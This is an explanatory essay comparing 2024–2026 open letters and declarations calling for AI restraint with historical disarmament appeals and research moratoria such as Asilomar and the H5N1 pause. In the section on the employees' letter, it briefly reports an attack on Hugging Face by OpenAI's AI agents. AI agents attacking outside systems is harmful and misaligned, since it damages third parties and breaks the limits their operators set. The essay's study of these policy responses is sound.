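In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, endorsed the letter. The signers said employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They asked every frontier company to accept four principles.

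| What the signers asked for | What has changed |
|---|---|
| No agreement that stops staff from criticising the company over risks, and no punishment for it | OpenAI dropped such terms for most former staff in May 2024, before the letter. Since 2026 California has banned contract terms that block certain reports to the authorities |
| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel |
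| A culture in which staff can criticise openly, if they protect trade secrets | Outsiders can hardly measure this |
| No retaliation against staff who go public after other channels fail | California's SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to the press |

About two weeks before the letter, OpenAI dropped the agreements because reporters had exposed them. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, already contained whistleblower protections when the letter appeared, so that idea didn't come from the signers. The signers did provide witnesses, including William Saunders, who told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 what he had seen at OpenAI. Their letter probably made it easier for SB 53's sponsors to keep the protections a year later, although no document shows that it was decisive.

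Even on this cautious reading, the thirteen signatories got closer to a lasting rule than the tens of thousands who signed the pause letter. Their request was easy to meet, because a reporting channel doesn't delay a product. OpenAI's own contracts were proof of the problem they described. Each company could also act alone without losing ground to a rival, as Google could in 2018 when its staff asked it to give up Project Maven.

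### A deadline at the end of 2026

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, meaning uses and behaviours that should never be allowed. The signers included ten Nobel Prize winners and two former heads of state, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but the companies' chief executives did not. The signers wanted the red lines in force, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

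The statement doesn't list the lines, but InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025) reports examples the organisers offered. These would forbid letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons, or building one that can copy or greatly improve itself without explicit human approval. They would also require that people be able to switch off any system at once if they lose meaningful control of it. The organisers welcomed companies' voluntary commitments but thought them insufficient. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, one of the three organisations that coordinated the call, wanted an independent world body "with teeth".

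Transformer predicted at the time that American opposition would prevent much from happening. A year later, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would take no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 24 November 2026, five weeks before the deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

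Fifteen months was very little time for rival powers to reach an enforceable agreement, so the call was always likely to miss its deadline. The deadline is still useful because on 1 January 2027 anyone will be able to tell whether governments did what the signers asked.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published a month after the red lines call, has no such date. Its signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. They didn't say who would decide whether either condition was met. Early signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden; and Prince Harry. The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults with the statement, in which 64% said superhuman AI should be developed only once it is proven safe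 and controllable, or never.

Few political demands have the support of both Bannon and Rice, so the statement is good evidence that people in both parties share the worry. The poll is weaker evidence, because a campaigning organisation commissioned it and people who answer a survey don't have to give anything up. Neither changed the position of the US government, which has the most influence over the leading developers. Trump told the General Assembly that his country would encourage AI and "not rein it in".

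### A letter from inside the companies

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared in late July 2026. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

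The signatories included Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Meta AI's chief scientist and senior people from Google DeepMind also signed. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that so much agreement was "striking" in an industry full of bitter rivalries.

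The letter's careful wording made this possible. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi, points out that the organisers asked for preparations for a later slowdown, not for a slowdown now. They also avoided words such as "pause" and didn't spell out the worst dangers, so people could sign regardless of their views on timing or extinction. Some readers missed the distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down now. CNN reported in its headline that employees were "calling for a slowdown", although Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

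That breadth came with disagreement about what the signers wanted. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. A government willing to grant the request would have found little in the letter about what to build.

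John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. It did well by that standard, since each laboratory could see its rivals' senior scientists on the list. Within a day or so, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the idea of pacing (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

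Schulman also hoped that laboratories would start designing such mechanisms without waiting for Washington, and some did. Seven weeks later, Amodei published his plan for pacing, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. But an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had disclosed the week before the letter, may well have prompted much of this response. Altman connected his remarks about slowing down with the attack, and Amodei cited it in his essay. The attack is unlikely to have prompted the letter itself, because the organisers had probably begun collecting signatures before the disclosure.

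The signers addressed the US government, which did little of what they asked. Trump ruled out international control in his speech, and the White House Accord covers companies' internal safeguards but not the speed of development. In October, however, his administration lifted a block that had kept American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. A joint effort would need shared testing of this kind, but nothing connects the decision to the letter.

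### Leaders who signed a letter of their own

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration at the UN. The text stands in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first 22 signers came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and other leaders could still add their names. They made three requests:

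1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

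The signers had more power than those of any earlier letter on AI, but they used little of it. Several of them lead governments that could make testing compulsory at home, yet they called on companies to arrange the "mandatory" tests. They asked states only to explore the institution. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't name the thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France weren't among the first signers, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

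Stubb would have liked a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and preferred to place it within the UN. The wording was mild because he wanted to leave that open, so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved, according to Enikos' *AI*. The leaders also did not ask for a pause.

About 400 scientists from 34 countries made a narrower proposal on 13 October, calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. Developers would at first isolate such models from outside networks. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the scientists considered voluntary commitments inadequate. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign, and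 has argued that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures. He may be right, but containment standards are a sensible answer to bad engineering too. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said days before the proposal that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

The Paris Call of 9 November was a successor to the leaders' declaration, which the Élysée named as one of five earlier efforts that had prepared the ground. The six governments that signed in Paris were France and five that had signed the declaration in September. The companies that signed promised to be able to shut their models down, which is more specific than anything in the September text. But the other fifteen countries from September weren't on the first list of signatories in Paris. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign either, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,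 took part in the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

CeSIA, a French safety group that helped coordinate the red lines call, complained that the Paris text was too weak. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the text contains no shared limits on risk and that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Støre had hoped in September that Britain would take up the subject when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the Paris meeting remotely and said he would. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, both belong to the G20, so he will at least be able to put the request to them.

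## Calls for disarmament by scientists and heads of state, and their fate

Heads of state asked one another for restraint long before the leaders' declaration on AI. In August 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited the other powers to a conference on peace and on "possible reduction in the excessive armaments which weigh upon all nations". Later calls came from two foreign ministers in the 1920s, eleven scientists and thinkers in 1955, Mikhail Gorbachev in 1986 and four retired American statesmen in 2007. Treaties limiting nuclear weapons followed the last two calls within a few years, though it is hard to tell how much the calls contributed to them.

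### The Tsar's conference

Nicholas was not known as a pacifist. According to the historian Carlton Hayes, quoted by Econlib, the finance minister, Count Witte, pushed him into the appeal for "very realistic considerations". Russia was poorer than its rivals, and Austria-Hungary was about to buy quick-firing field guns that Russia could hardly afford to match. The Spectator reported in October 1898 that a newspaper correspondent who interviewed Russian ministers that autumn had found Witte jubilant at escaping the endless demands for money for weapons. The same correspondent was convinced that the Tsar meant what he said, so the appeal may have been both sincere and a way to save money.

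Other governments replied politely. US Secretary of State Day wrote in September 1898 (*Mr. Day to Mr. Hitchcock*) that the president "cordially concurs in the spirit" of the proposal but could not reduce American forces during the war with Spain, although the fighting had stopped a month earlier. By January 1899 Russia was asking only for a fixed-term freeze on forces and military budgets, and a freeze on new types of weapon. The Spectator described the continental press as respectful but "uniformly discouraging", and Russian newspapers said that Russia would not reduce its armaments alone.

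Delegates from 26 states met at The Hague in May. Germany's military delegate argued that a cap on troops would be unfair because a country's strength also depends on its railways, its reserves and how long its soldiers serve. The conference set no limits, and in the Final Act, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, the delegates only called restricting military spending "extremely desirable".

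They did agree to set up the Permanent Court of Arbitration, a standing list of judges from whom states in a dispute can choose, and they wrote rules for war on land. They also banned expanding bullets, some gas shells and, for five years, dropping explosives from balloons. History Today's *Hague Rules OK* describes a conference that tried to prevent conflict but "ended up rewriting the laws of war instead".

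The Final Act of a second conference in 1907 merely confirmed the resolution on military spending. Ten years after the first conference, Britain and Germany were racing to build battleships. The ban on gas failed in the First World War, partly because it covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread gas. At Ypres in 1915, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas, so their government could argue that they had not broken the ban. Both sides later fired gas shells too.

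By 1929 more of the Hague agreements had survived than seemed likely in 1915. Governments had adopted a broader ban on using chemical weapons in 1925, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration was still open, as it is today. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg judges held that the Hague rules on land warfare, as revised in 1907, had become binding even on states that never accepted them.

### A treaty against war

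In April 1927 the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, proposed that France and the United States promise never to fight each other. France feared Germany and wanted closer ties with the United States. The US Secretary of State, Frank Kellogg, saw the offer as something like an alliance, so he proposed opening it to all countries. Fifteen states signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact in Paris in August 1928, and more than 60 eventually joined. They renounced war "as an instrument of national policy" and agreed to settle disputes only by peaceful means.

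The pact was a binding treaty, but it had no limits on arms, no inspectors and no penalties. Each government kept the right to defend itself and to decide what counted as defence. The US Senate approved the pact by 85 votes to one in January 1929 and voted within weeks to build 15 new cruisers.

By 1938 Japan had seized Manchuria and invaded the rest of China, and Italy had conquered Ethiopia, although all four countries had joined the Kellogg-Briand Pact. Prosecutors at Nuremberg still relied on the pact to charge German leaders with waging aggressive war, and the founders of the United Nations wrote a similar ban on war into its Charter in 1945.

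The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the pact began the decline of conquest, because states stopped recognising territory taken by force. In 1932 the United States cited the pact when it refused to recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria, which supports their argument. Conquest became much rarer after 1945, but nuclear weapons, American military power and the end of European empires arrived in the same decades, and the pact's effect is hard to separate from theirs. Hathaway and Shapiro are therefore more convincing about how the law changed than about how much peace the change produced.

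### Eleven signers with no weapons

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote a manifesto after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. Albert Einstein signed it days before he died, and Russell published it in London on 9 July 1955. The eleven signers, some communist and some strongly anti-communist, urged readers to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest." They asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their aims and to settle disputes peacefully.

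The 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto argued that a ban on nuclear weapons would not be enough, because if war came, both sides would start making hydrogen bombs again, whatever they had agreed in peacetime. It still supported a ban as a way to reduce tension.

No government changed its policy in response. The world had fewer than 3,000 nuclear warheads when the manifesto appeared, more than 37,000 ten years later and over 60,000 after thirty years.

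The manifesto did lead to a series of private meetings. In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and the Pugwash conferences have continued ever since. In the 1960s, American participants tried to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous because the other side would respond by building more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when President Johnson made it in 1967. Five years later, both governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted such defences.

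In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits these contacts with part of that change. Sceptics can point out that missile defences were expensive and worked badly, so both governments had reason to limit them anyway. The scientists probably helped most by giving Soviet officials arguments they could use at home. The treaty came 17 years after the manifesto and did not limit bombs.

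### A plan to reach zero by 2000

Gorbachev proposed a date. On 14 January 1986, ten months after becoming Soviet leader, he wrote to President Reagan with a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by the year 2000, and he announced it publicly the next day. It had three stages:

1. The two superpowers would halve their long-range nuclear weapons over five to eight years and remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe.
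2. From 1990, Britain, France and China would join by freezing their arsenals, and all nuclear powers would give up short-range weapons and nuclear tests.
3. From 1995, everyone would destroy what was left.

In the first stage, each superpower would keep no more than 6,000 warheads on weapons able to reach the other's territory, according to the Soviet text published by the National Security Archive, a research centre that collects declassified documents. Gorbachev also wanted to ban weapons in space. The ban was aimed at Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a missile shield.

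The plan came from the Soviet General Staff, which began drafting it in spring 1985. According to first-hand accounts collected in the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016), the officers thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, giving Moscow a propaganda point. They also thought that if Washington did accept, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev saw another use for the plan. His spokesman and biographer, Andrey Grachev, wrote that by adopting it Gorbachev "trapped" his own generals into supporting deep cuts.

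American officials were suspicious too. The head of the US disarmament agency called the plan "largely propaganda", and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger thought its purpose was to kill SDI. Reagan disagreed. He wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down", and he asked his advisers why anyone should wait until 2000. In public he welcomed the proposal and noted that it built on his own earlier ones (Reagan Library, 1986).

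Reagan's officials gave him the options of conceding nothing, answering only the first stage of Gorbachev's plan, or offering a full plan in return. He chose the second. Most allies advised caution, and Margaret Thatcher strongly opposed giving up the American nuclear weapons that protected Europe. Reagan's reply of 22 February addressed only medium-range missiles, and Gorbachev concluded that the West had dismissed his plan.

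### Reykjavik and the treaty of 1987

Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986. American officials expected to discuss ceilings on missile warheads and did not predict in their briefing papers that Gorbachev would push for abolition. Within two days the leaders came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons.

The 1986 Reykjavik talks between Reagan and Gorbachev failed over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defence programme. Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to laboratories for ten years. Reagan refused but offered to share the results, comparing missile defences to the gas masks that armies kept after banning chemical weapons. Gorbachev replied that the United States wouldn't even share milking machines. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American negotiators that their terms required "an exceptional level of trust" (quoted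 in Savranskaya and Blanton, *The Reykjavik File*, 2006).

By 30 October Gorbachev was willing to allow some tests of missile defences outside the laboratory, though not in space. In Savranskaya and Blanton's account, this came too late, and the chance was gone within weeks. A scandal over secret arms sales to Iran was about to weaken Reagan and remove some of his aides, and on 3 November he signed a directive that left out abolition. The American military then warned that even giving up only ballistic missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces.

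One smaller result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. That February, Gorbachev dropped his demand that a deal on SDI come before any deal on medium-range missiles. He had already moved towards Reagan's "zero option" of 1981, under which both sides would give up such missiles in Europe. On Grachev's account, the Americans who drafted the zero option hadn't expected the other side to accept it either, so the treaty grew out of two offers that their own drafters had expected to be refused.

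Under the treaty, the two countries had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to NATO (2019). Each side also let the other's inspectors visit its bases, a practice Soviet leaders had resisted for decades.

Ten years after Gorbachev's announcement, those missiles were gone, and the United States and Russia were cutting their long-range forces under the 1991 START treaty. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, the same number as in Gorbachev's plan. More than 30,000 warheads still existed on the date he had set for eliminating them all.

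The INF Treaty lasted about thirty years, ending on 2 August 2019. In 2013 the United States first accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, Russia admitted in 2017 that the missile existed but said it was legal, and accused the United States of violations in turn. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001 as scheduled, so no inspector had the right to settle the dispute. China, which had never joined, had meanwhile built many missiles of the forbidden type, and American officials cited this as another reason to leave. NATO holds Russia solely responsible. That view fits the evidence about the missile, but it explains less well why Washington gave up on a settlement.

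### Four statesmen and a president

On 4 January 2007 the *Wall Street Journal* published an article in which George Shultz, Henry Kissinger, William Perry and Sam Nunn called for a world free of nuclear weapons. All four were veterans of American security policy, and Shultz had been with Reagan at Reykjavik. They thought deterrence was becoming less reliable and more dangerous as more countries, and perhaps terrorists, sought the bomb. They proposed steps such as cutting arsenals, taking missiles off high alert and securing bomb-making materials.

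They were two Republicans and two Democrats who had spent their careers managing nuclear weapons, so they were hard to dismiss as naive. Both main candidates for president in 2008 endorsed the goal. In Prague on 5 April 2009, Barack Obama committed the United States to seeking "a world without nuclear weapons", though he added that this might not happen in his lifetime and that the country would keep an effective arsenal until then.

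A year later, Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START, also in Prague. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. But Obama's speech can't have started the talks, because he and Medvedev had announced them in London four days before he gave it. They needed a new treaty anyway, since the 1991 agreement and its inspections would expire in December 2009.

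The 2007 article may have mattered more for ratification. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and New START passed in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Shultz and Kissinger had publicly urged their party to support it. Obama also promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, so the campaign for abolition ended up helping to fund new weapons plants.

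Ten years after the article, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright. No country that has them joined.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, while promising to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too, but President Trump did not accept, because he wanted a treaty that included China. His under secretary for arms control said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

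The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must not be started. Reagan and Gorbachev had said nearly the same in Geneva in 1985. According to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*, the new declaration promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no deadline or format and includes no commitment to a treaty. Leaders are still repeating the Geneva statement, although every binding limit that the United States and Russia later placed on their arsenals has ended.

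### How much of the fall appeals can claim

The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since Gorbachev announced his plan. The figures below include retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

| Date | Warheads in the world | Average fall per year since the date above |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | More than 70,000 | |
| 2007 | About 26,000 | About 2,100 |
| January 2026 | 12,187 | About 730 |

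The peak figure comes from the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor*, as reported by L'Orient Today. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, estimated the 2007 figure at the time. The latest figure comes from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook.

About three-quarters of the fall in warheads came before the 2007 article. Even if the article and the Prague speech had caused every later reduction, they would account for less than a quarter of the total. Their true share must be far smaller, because fewer than half of the warheads that existed in 2007 were still operational, and many of the others were already waiting to be dismantled.

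Gorbachev's plan has a better claim to have reduced the number of warheads, though the INF Treaty, which followed from it most directly, accounted for only a small part of the reduction. The main Soviet missile covered by the treaty carried three warheads, and most of the others carried one. Even if all 2,692 missiles had carried three, the total would be about 8,100 warheads, or 14% of the fall since 1986. The treaty also let each side keep the warheads from the missiles it destroyed.

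Most of the rest went after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The two sides withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through reciprocal promises in 1991, Russia could no longer afford its old arsenal, and the United States paid for some of the dismantling. Arsenals can also shrink without better relations or appeals for disarmament. The American stockpile fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 22,217 in 1989 while the Soviet stockpile kept growing, largely because the American military retired old weapons faster than it replaced them.

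But the appeals deserve some credit alongside the end of the Cold War, because the arms talks helped to end it. The INF Treaty was signed almost two years before the Berlin Wall fell. In a book that combines American and Soviet transcripts, Savranskaya and Blanton argue that the summits helped both sides learn, according to the National Security Archive (2016). By this account, Gorbachev's plan contributed to the political change that later made the larger cuts possible. That is plausible, but the Soviet Union's economic decline and the revolutions in Eastern Europe also contributed, and there is no way to calculate how much each mattered.

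The decline in the world's nuclear warheads may be nearly over. About 9,745 warheads were in military stockpiles in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The world total fell only because the United States and Russia were dismantling retired warheads, and SIPRI expects new warheads to enter the stockpiles faster than old ones are dismantled before long.

### Gestures, interests and changing standards

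People who regard such appeals as gestures have plenty of evidence. Senators could vote for both the Kellogg–Briand Pact and cruisers in the same winter because the pact didn't require them to give anything up. The Soviet officers who drafted the 1986 plan expected it to fail. A leader who calls for abolition gets applause immediately and will usually have left office by the deadline for eliminating the weapons.

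Others see the appeals as cover for a country's interests. Witte wanted to save money, Briand wanted American support, and the Soviet General Staff wanted a world in which its tanks would count for more. The same could be said of the 2007 article, since the United States would be the strongest military power in a world without nuclear weapons. These interests are a good reason to read an offer's terms closely, but not to dismiss it, because a government that gains from a limit also has a reason to keep it. Gorbachev's desire to spend less on weapons made his offer more believable.

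The third view is that appeals slowly change what people think acceptable. The change isn't steady, since armies used gas openly in 1915, after the Hague ban of 1899. But that ban led to a broader one in 1925 and eventually to a treaty under which states destroyed their stocks. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues that a similar taboo has helped to prevent the use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and that protest movements and scientists helped to build it.

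Fear of retaliation would explain much of that record as well. Surveys suggest that the taboo is weaker among the public than Tannenwald's argument implies. In 2015, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imagined war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would spare 20,000 American soldiers. About 60% said they would approve of the strike, even when it would kill two million civilians. People might choose differently in a real war, and presidents have been more reluctant than these respondents. Still, a taboo that most citizens would drop in wartime can't be the only reason presidents have held back.

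The evidence for slow change is strongest where later officials cited the earlier text, as they did at Nuremberg and over Manchuria, and weakest where leaders merely keep repeating the words.

### What the calls that led to treaties had in common

| Call | Could the callers cut arms themselves? | Did a main rival already want part of it? | Could each side check the other? | Limits on arms that followed |
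|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsar's note, 1898 | Yes | No | No | None |
| Kellogg–Briand Pact, 1928 | Yes, but it asked for no cuts | Not applicable | No | None |
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, 1955 | No | No | No | None directly |
| Gorbachev's plan, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes, once he accepted inspections | INF Treaty, START |
| 2007 article and Prague speech | The four writers no, Obama yes | Yes | Yes, until 2020 | New START |

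Power over the weapons was necessary but not enough, since the Tsar had it and failed. Gorbachev also had a counterpart in Reagan, who had wanted the same thing for years, and he offered to give up more than twice as many missiles as he asked the United States to give up. A historian writing for War on the Rocks also credits the American negotiator Paul Nitze, who was skilled at handling the bureaucracy that Reagan's ambition alarmed. These five cases can't prove a rule, especially since they were chosen because they are famous.

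It also mattered that negotiators could agree on one part of disarmament separately. Abolishing nuclear weapons was out of reach in 1986, but medium-range missiles were easy to define, count and destroy, and the two governments could agree on them while still disagreeing about SDI. The signers of the Kellogg–Briand Pact had renounced war as an instrument of national policy, without any smaller commitment that inspectors could check.

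Inspections under both the INF Treaty and New START ended before the limits did, and the United States came to object that neither treaty covered China. China has more than 600 warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), while the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each. A freeze would keep China far behind, and an equal ceiling near the American level would let it build thousands more. An analyst told Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, that China avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations in Shenzhen. Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France too. The delegates at The Hague had the same difficulty in 1899, when they could not find a limit that every army considered fair.

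## Pauses that people imposed on themselves: gene research, nuclear tests and weapons cuts

In July 1974 eleven biologists signed a letter asking their colleagues to halt certain experiments and promising to stop doing them too. The signers could carry out part of this request themselves, whereas the eleven people who signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto had no nuclear weapons to give up.

### Seven months without certain experiments

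By 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had learned to join DNA from different species and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so a dangerous gene might spread from a laboratory to people.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already tried stopping alone in the early 1970s, when he gave up an experiment with a monkey tumour virus after a colleague warned him about the risk. Other scientists later asked for the materials to do the same kind of experiment, according to Time's *Doomsday*. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. Because stopping alone had only left the work to others, he and a committee of colleagues called for everyone to stop.

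In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signers also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Cohen and Boyer, who could most easily have gone ahead with these experiments, both signed.

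The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 participants. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that most of the work should resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments needed only laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while the riskiest of those allowed needed air locks, showers and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed on hold, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

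The original pause had lasted seven months. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997 for a US bioethics commission, says no violations are known. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed", but nobody can be sure of that because nobody inspected the laboratories. Still, a biologist had little to gain from cheating in secret, since a discovery earns credit only once it is published. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists complied at first because they were worried about the hazard, and later because they saw that a breach could turn the public against their research.

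### How guidelines replaced the promise

The Asilomar recommendations were voluntary too, and they didn't hold for long. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH director in 1975, recalled that by 1976 they "were losing their hold on the scientists" (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). Some local communities were also threatening to regulate or ban the research.

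On 23 June 1976 Fredrickson issued guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. NIH (1976) applied them to its own laboratories and to everyone it funded, which covered the great majority of recombinant DNA research. The guidelines weren't law, and Congress passed none of the dozen or so bills on the subject, but NIH could withdraw funding from scientists who broke them. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency shouldn't regulate research it pays for, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. He was right about the conflict of interest, but NIH's power over researchers also came from funding them.

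Cook-Deegan found two breaches of the guidelines. In early 1977 two researchers in San Francisco copied rat genes using a carrier molecule that an NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. They had misunderstood the rules at first, and the carrier turned out to be safe. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the guidelines by putting recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy. He had to resign as head of his department and lost several grants.

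Fredrickson admits that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, but he had included no procedure for revising them, so they stayed practically unchanged for two and a half years. In January 1979 NIH exempted many experiments that it now judged harmless. Cook-Deegan believes that if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible, more scientists would have broken them. He compares the scientists to racing drivers, who will hold their positions for a few laps after an accident but won't accept a permanent limit on their engines.

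A later version of the guidelines was still in force in August 2026, when NIH proposed to replace it with a policy covering a much wider range of biological hazards (NIH's *Request for Comment*, 2026). Any institution that receives NIH money would have to apply the new policy to all its biomedical laboratory research on such hazards, including research funded by others. NIH planned to publish the final policy in autumn 2026 (NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, 2026).

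### Sixty days that became a year

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass easily from person to person. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape, or that terrorists might copy the work.

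On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause, according to Nature's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). It covered experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) lists 39 researchers, a large part of a small field.

The researchers extended the pause to give governments time to review their safety rules. After almost eight months, three of the leading researchers argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. Forty scientists declared the pause over on 23 January 2013. It had lasted about six times as long as they had first promised.

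Researchers ended their moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses when the Netherlands was ready for the work to resume but the United States and Japan were not, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Fouchier planned to restart within weeks the part of his work that NIH didn't fund. Kawaoka still had to wait for the American rules because of his funding, though his pledge no longer bound him.

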